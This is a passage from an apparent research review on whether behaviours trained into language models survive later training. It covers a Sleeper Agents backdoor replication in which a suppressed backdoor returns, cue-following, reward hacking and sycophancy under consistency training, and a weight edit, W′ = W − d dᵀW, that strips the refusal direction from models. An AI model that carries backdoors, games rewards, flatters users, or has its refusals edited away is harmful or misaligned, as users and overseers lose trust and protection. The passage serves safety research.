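The second column refers to private reasoning that the researchers had the model write and then deleted from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that such data made the backdoor more durable, but here it made the backdoor less durable in both models. They had also found larger models more resistant, though they tested this with reinforcement learning, and here the smaller model was more resistant. Whether one organism survived depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates,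 but the better optimiser showed no such advantage in the work on 15 backdoors.

The replication used models that had already had safety training, unlike the original, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. But it does show that details few people would consider part of the route can decide the outcome. With so few model organisms, a researcher who had built only one row of this table could have reached a very different conclusion depending on the row.

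It also contains the clearest case of suppression. After pirate training seemed to remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, and the backdoor came back. The pirate training had presumably taught the model a way of answering that took over whenever the trigger appeared, while leaving the old mechanism in place. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared and returned within a single round of training, with no change in the data, so whether a behaviour appears to have been removed can depend on when the model is tested.

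### When the later training targets the behaviour

In the experiments so far, the later training was unrelated to the installed behaviour. Another experiment installed a behaviour in one way and compared methods of removing it. Researchers used demonstrations to train three models to pick whichever answer a cue pointed to in multiple-choice questions. The cue was a piece of grading code, a line of metadata or the opinion of a supposed authority. They then tried to remove the habit by training the models on questions with the same cues, using feedback that favoured the correct answers.

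Supervised training reduced the habit by 83 per cent on average (63 to 94 per cent across models and cues). Two kinds of on-policy reinforcement learning reduced it by 13 per cent and DPO by 9 per cent, nearly all of it from one case.

Reinforcement learning failed to remove the behaviour because the models followed the cue every time, so all the sampled answers to a question earned the same reward. The same problem makes it hard to install a rare behaviour. On Llama 3.2 3B, runs with two random seeds removed most of the habit of following grading code, and a run with a third seed removed none. A weaker behaviour would be much easier to train away because the sampled answers would more often earn different rewards. If a model recommended Italian 12 per cent of the time, about 64 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain both Italian and other recommendations.

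DPO has a different problem, because its loss depends on how much more likely the correct answer has become relative to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer once in a billion tries, and training makes that answer 10,000 times more likely. With β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0001 and can barely fall further. But the model still gives the correct answer only once in 100,000 tries, so it follows the cue practically every time.

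This ranking has major limitations. The researchers knew what habit they had installed, so they could use supervised training to overwrite it on the same questions where it occurred. A developer looking for an unknown behaviour has no such data. Also, the largest of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, already followed the cues between 89 and 98 per cent of the time before the installation, so its results concern a habit it already had. DPO's one success was on this model, where it cut the use of metadata from 99 to 31 per cent, but a further round of preference training on correct answers raised it again to 90.5 per cent.

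After supervised removal, the smaller models followed the cues about as often as models that had never learned to. The researchers describe this as erasure, but equal rates could also result from suppression. In follow-up tests, which are more informative, they found little sign of a hidden mechanism that could return. More supervised training on unrelated questions reduced what remained of the habit, and preference training raised it only slightly, from about 47 to 52 per cent.

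### When a model trains on its own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to give consistent answers, usually without using correct answers as training data. The model might generate several answers and learn from the one it is most confident in, or learn to answer a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven such methods to 108 model organisms.

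The methods that train on generated answers reduced emergent misalignment in 72 per cent of runs and reward hacking in 63 per cent. They reduced sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, in only 25 per cent of runs and usually made it worse. A method that matches the model's activations on prompts with and without the cue had stronger effects in the same directions. It lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raised sycophancy by 19.

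Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces whatever is already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. By their measure, the answers of two different models diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. When they trained models on a single self-written answer, without any selection, reward hacking still fell by 7 points and sycophancy hardly changed. It therefore seems that training on self-written text is enough to weaken a varied behaviour, and that selecting or refining the answers strengthens a uniform one.

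Sycophancy barely increased in models that had already been through ordinary assistant training. All the organisms learned from examples with LoRA, so the study doesn't compare routes. But it suggests that a uniform behaviour may outlast a varied one under this kind of training, whichever route produced it.

### Behaviours installed by reinforcement learning

There is very little evidence on how long behaviours installed by reinforcement learning last. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for beneficial traits, then fine-tuned them on bad medical advice. They also fine-tuned a version from before the reinforcement learning on bad medical advice, and its scores on two health benchmarks fell by 0.35 and 0.30. The rewarded model deteriorated less, and its advantage was greater on broad alignment tests than on health questions.

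They call this result preliminary. The comparison model had none of this reinforcement learning, so the benefit might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding good traits. The test also used harmful data, so it measures both how readily a model picks up a bad habit and how firmly it holds a good one.

Studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of the abilities a model already had, but this doesn't show whether the model will keep the new behaviour through the next stage of training. A change that stays close to the starting model might even be easier to undo. To test this, researchers would need to train the same behaviour into two copies of a model, one with rewards and one with demonstrations, until both show it equally often. They could then give both copies the same unrelated training and compare how often the behaviour still appears.

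### Steering after further training

Later training does not change a vector that is added while the model runs, but it can change the network around it so that the vector no longer has the same effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a related case by building the steering into the weights and then training the model further.

They removed refusal from five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by editing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

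W′ = W − d dᵀW

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If d = (1, 0) and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so its output no longer has any component along d. In two of the models they removed only part of the direction. They also made answers shorter by strengthening a direction for brevity.

The edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent on average. Supervised training on data in which about one answer in 1,000 was a refusal brought them back to 61 per cent. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, refusals were at 7 per cent. Answers mostly stayed shorter after both kinds of training, though two of the five models lost much of this effect under supervised training. These results fit a simple account in which steering lasts until the training data favour the opposite behaviour. Because the datasets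 differ, the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself disturbs steering less.

Even where refusal had largely returned, training had restored only about 1 per cent of the matrices' original strength along d, and that small change had little in common with what the edit had removed. In the example, training might turn the top row from (0, 0) into (0.01, −0.02). The layer now writes very faintly along d again, but the new row is at right angles to the old (2, 1), so it responds to different inputs. The models must therefore have been refusing by some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not trace.

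Glass and colleagues didn't reapply the refusal direction after training, so we don't know whether it would have stopped the new refusals. They expect that it wouldn't. Gupta and Gupta, however, found that a direction from their original model still controlled prompt-following after supervised training and after DPO. Their training had strengthened the existing circuit, whereas Glass and colleagues had cut the existing circuit before training. A steering vector may therefore keep working as long as later training builds on the mechanism it acts on, but two experiments are limited evidence.

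### What survival says about the mechanism

In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, the behaviour disappeared but its mechanism apparently remained. In the refusal experiment, the edit remained but largely stopped affecting behaviour. A researcher therefore can't infer from a behaviour's survival alone that its original mechanism also survived.

Longer survival doesn't mean that a route produced a different mechanism, because two models can use the same mechanism at different strengths. Suppose each model chooses between an Italian dish and one alternative, and the Italian dish leads by 6 logits in the first model and by 3 in the second. The models recommend it 99.8 and 95 per cent of the time, so they look closely matched. If later training lowers both leads by 4 logits, the rates become 88 and 27 per cent. The first behaviour seems far more durable, but the only difference was its larger initial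 lead, which was hard to see from the original rates.

Survival also depends on which weights the later training changes. Training on pirate chat without any triggers may barely affect the weights that a backdoor relies on, so even a shallow backdoor can persist because it is isolated. A general preference that is active in every conversation is more exposed to later training.

Researchers could use the cross-test to separate these possibilities by finding the direction in the model before the later training and removing it from the model afterwards. If this stopped a surviving behaviour, the model would still be relying on the same direction. If the behaviour continued, the model would now be producing it in a different way.
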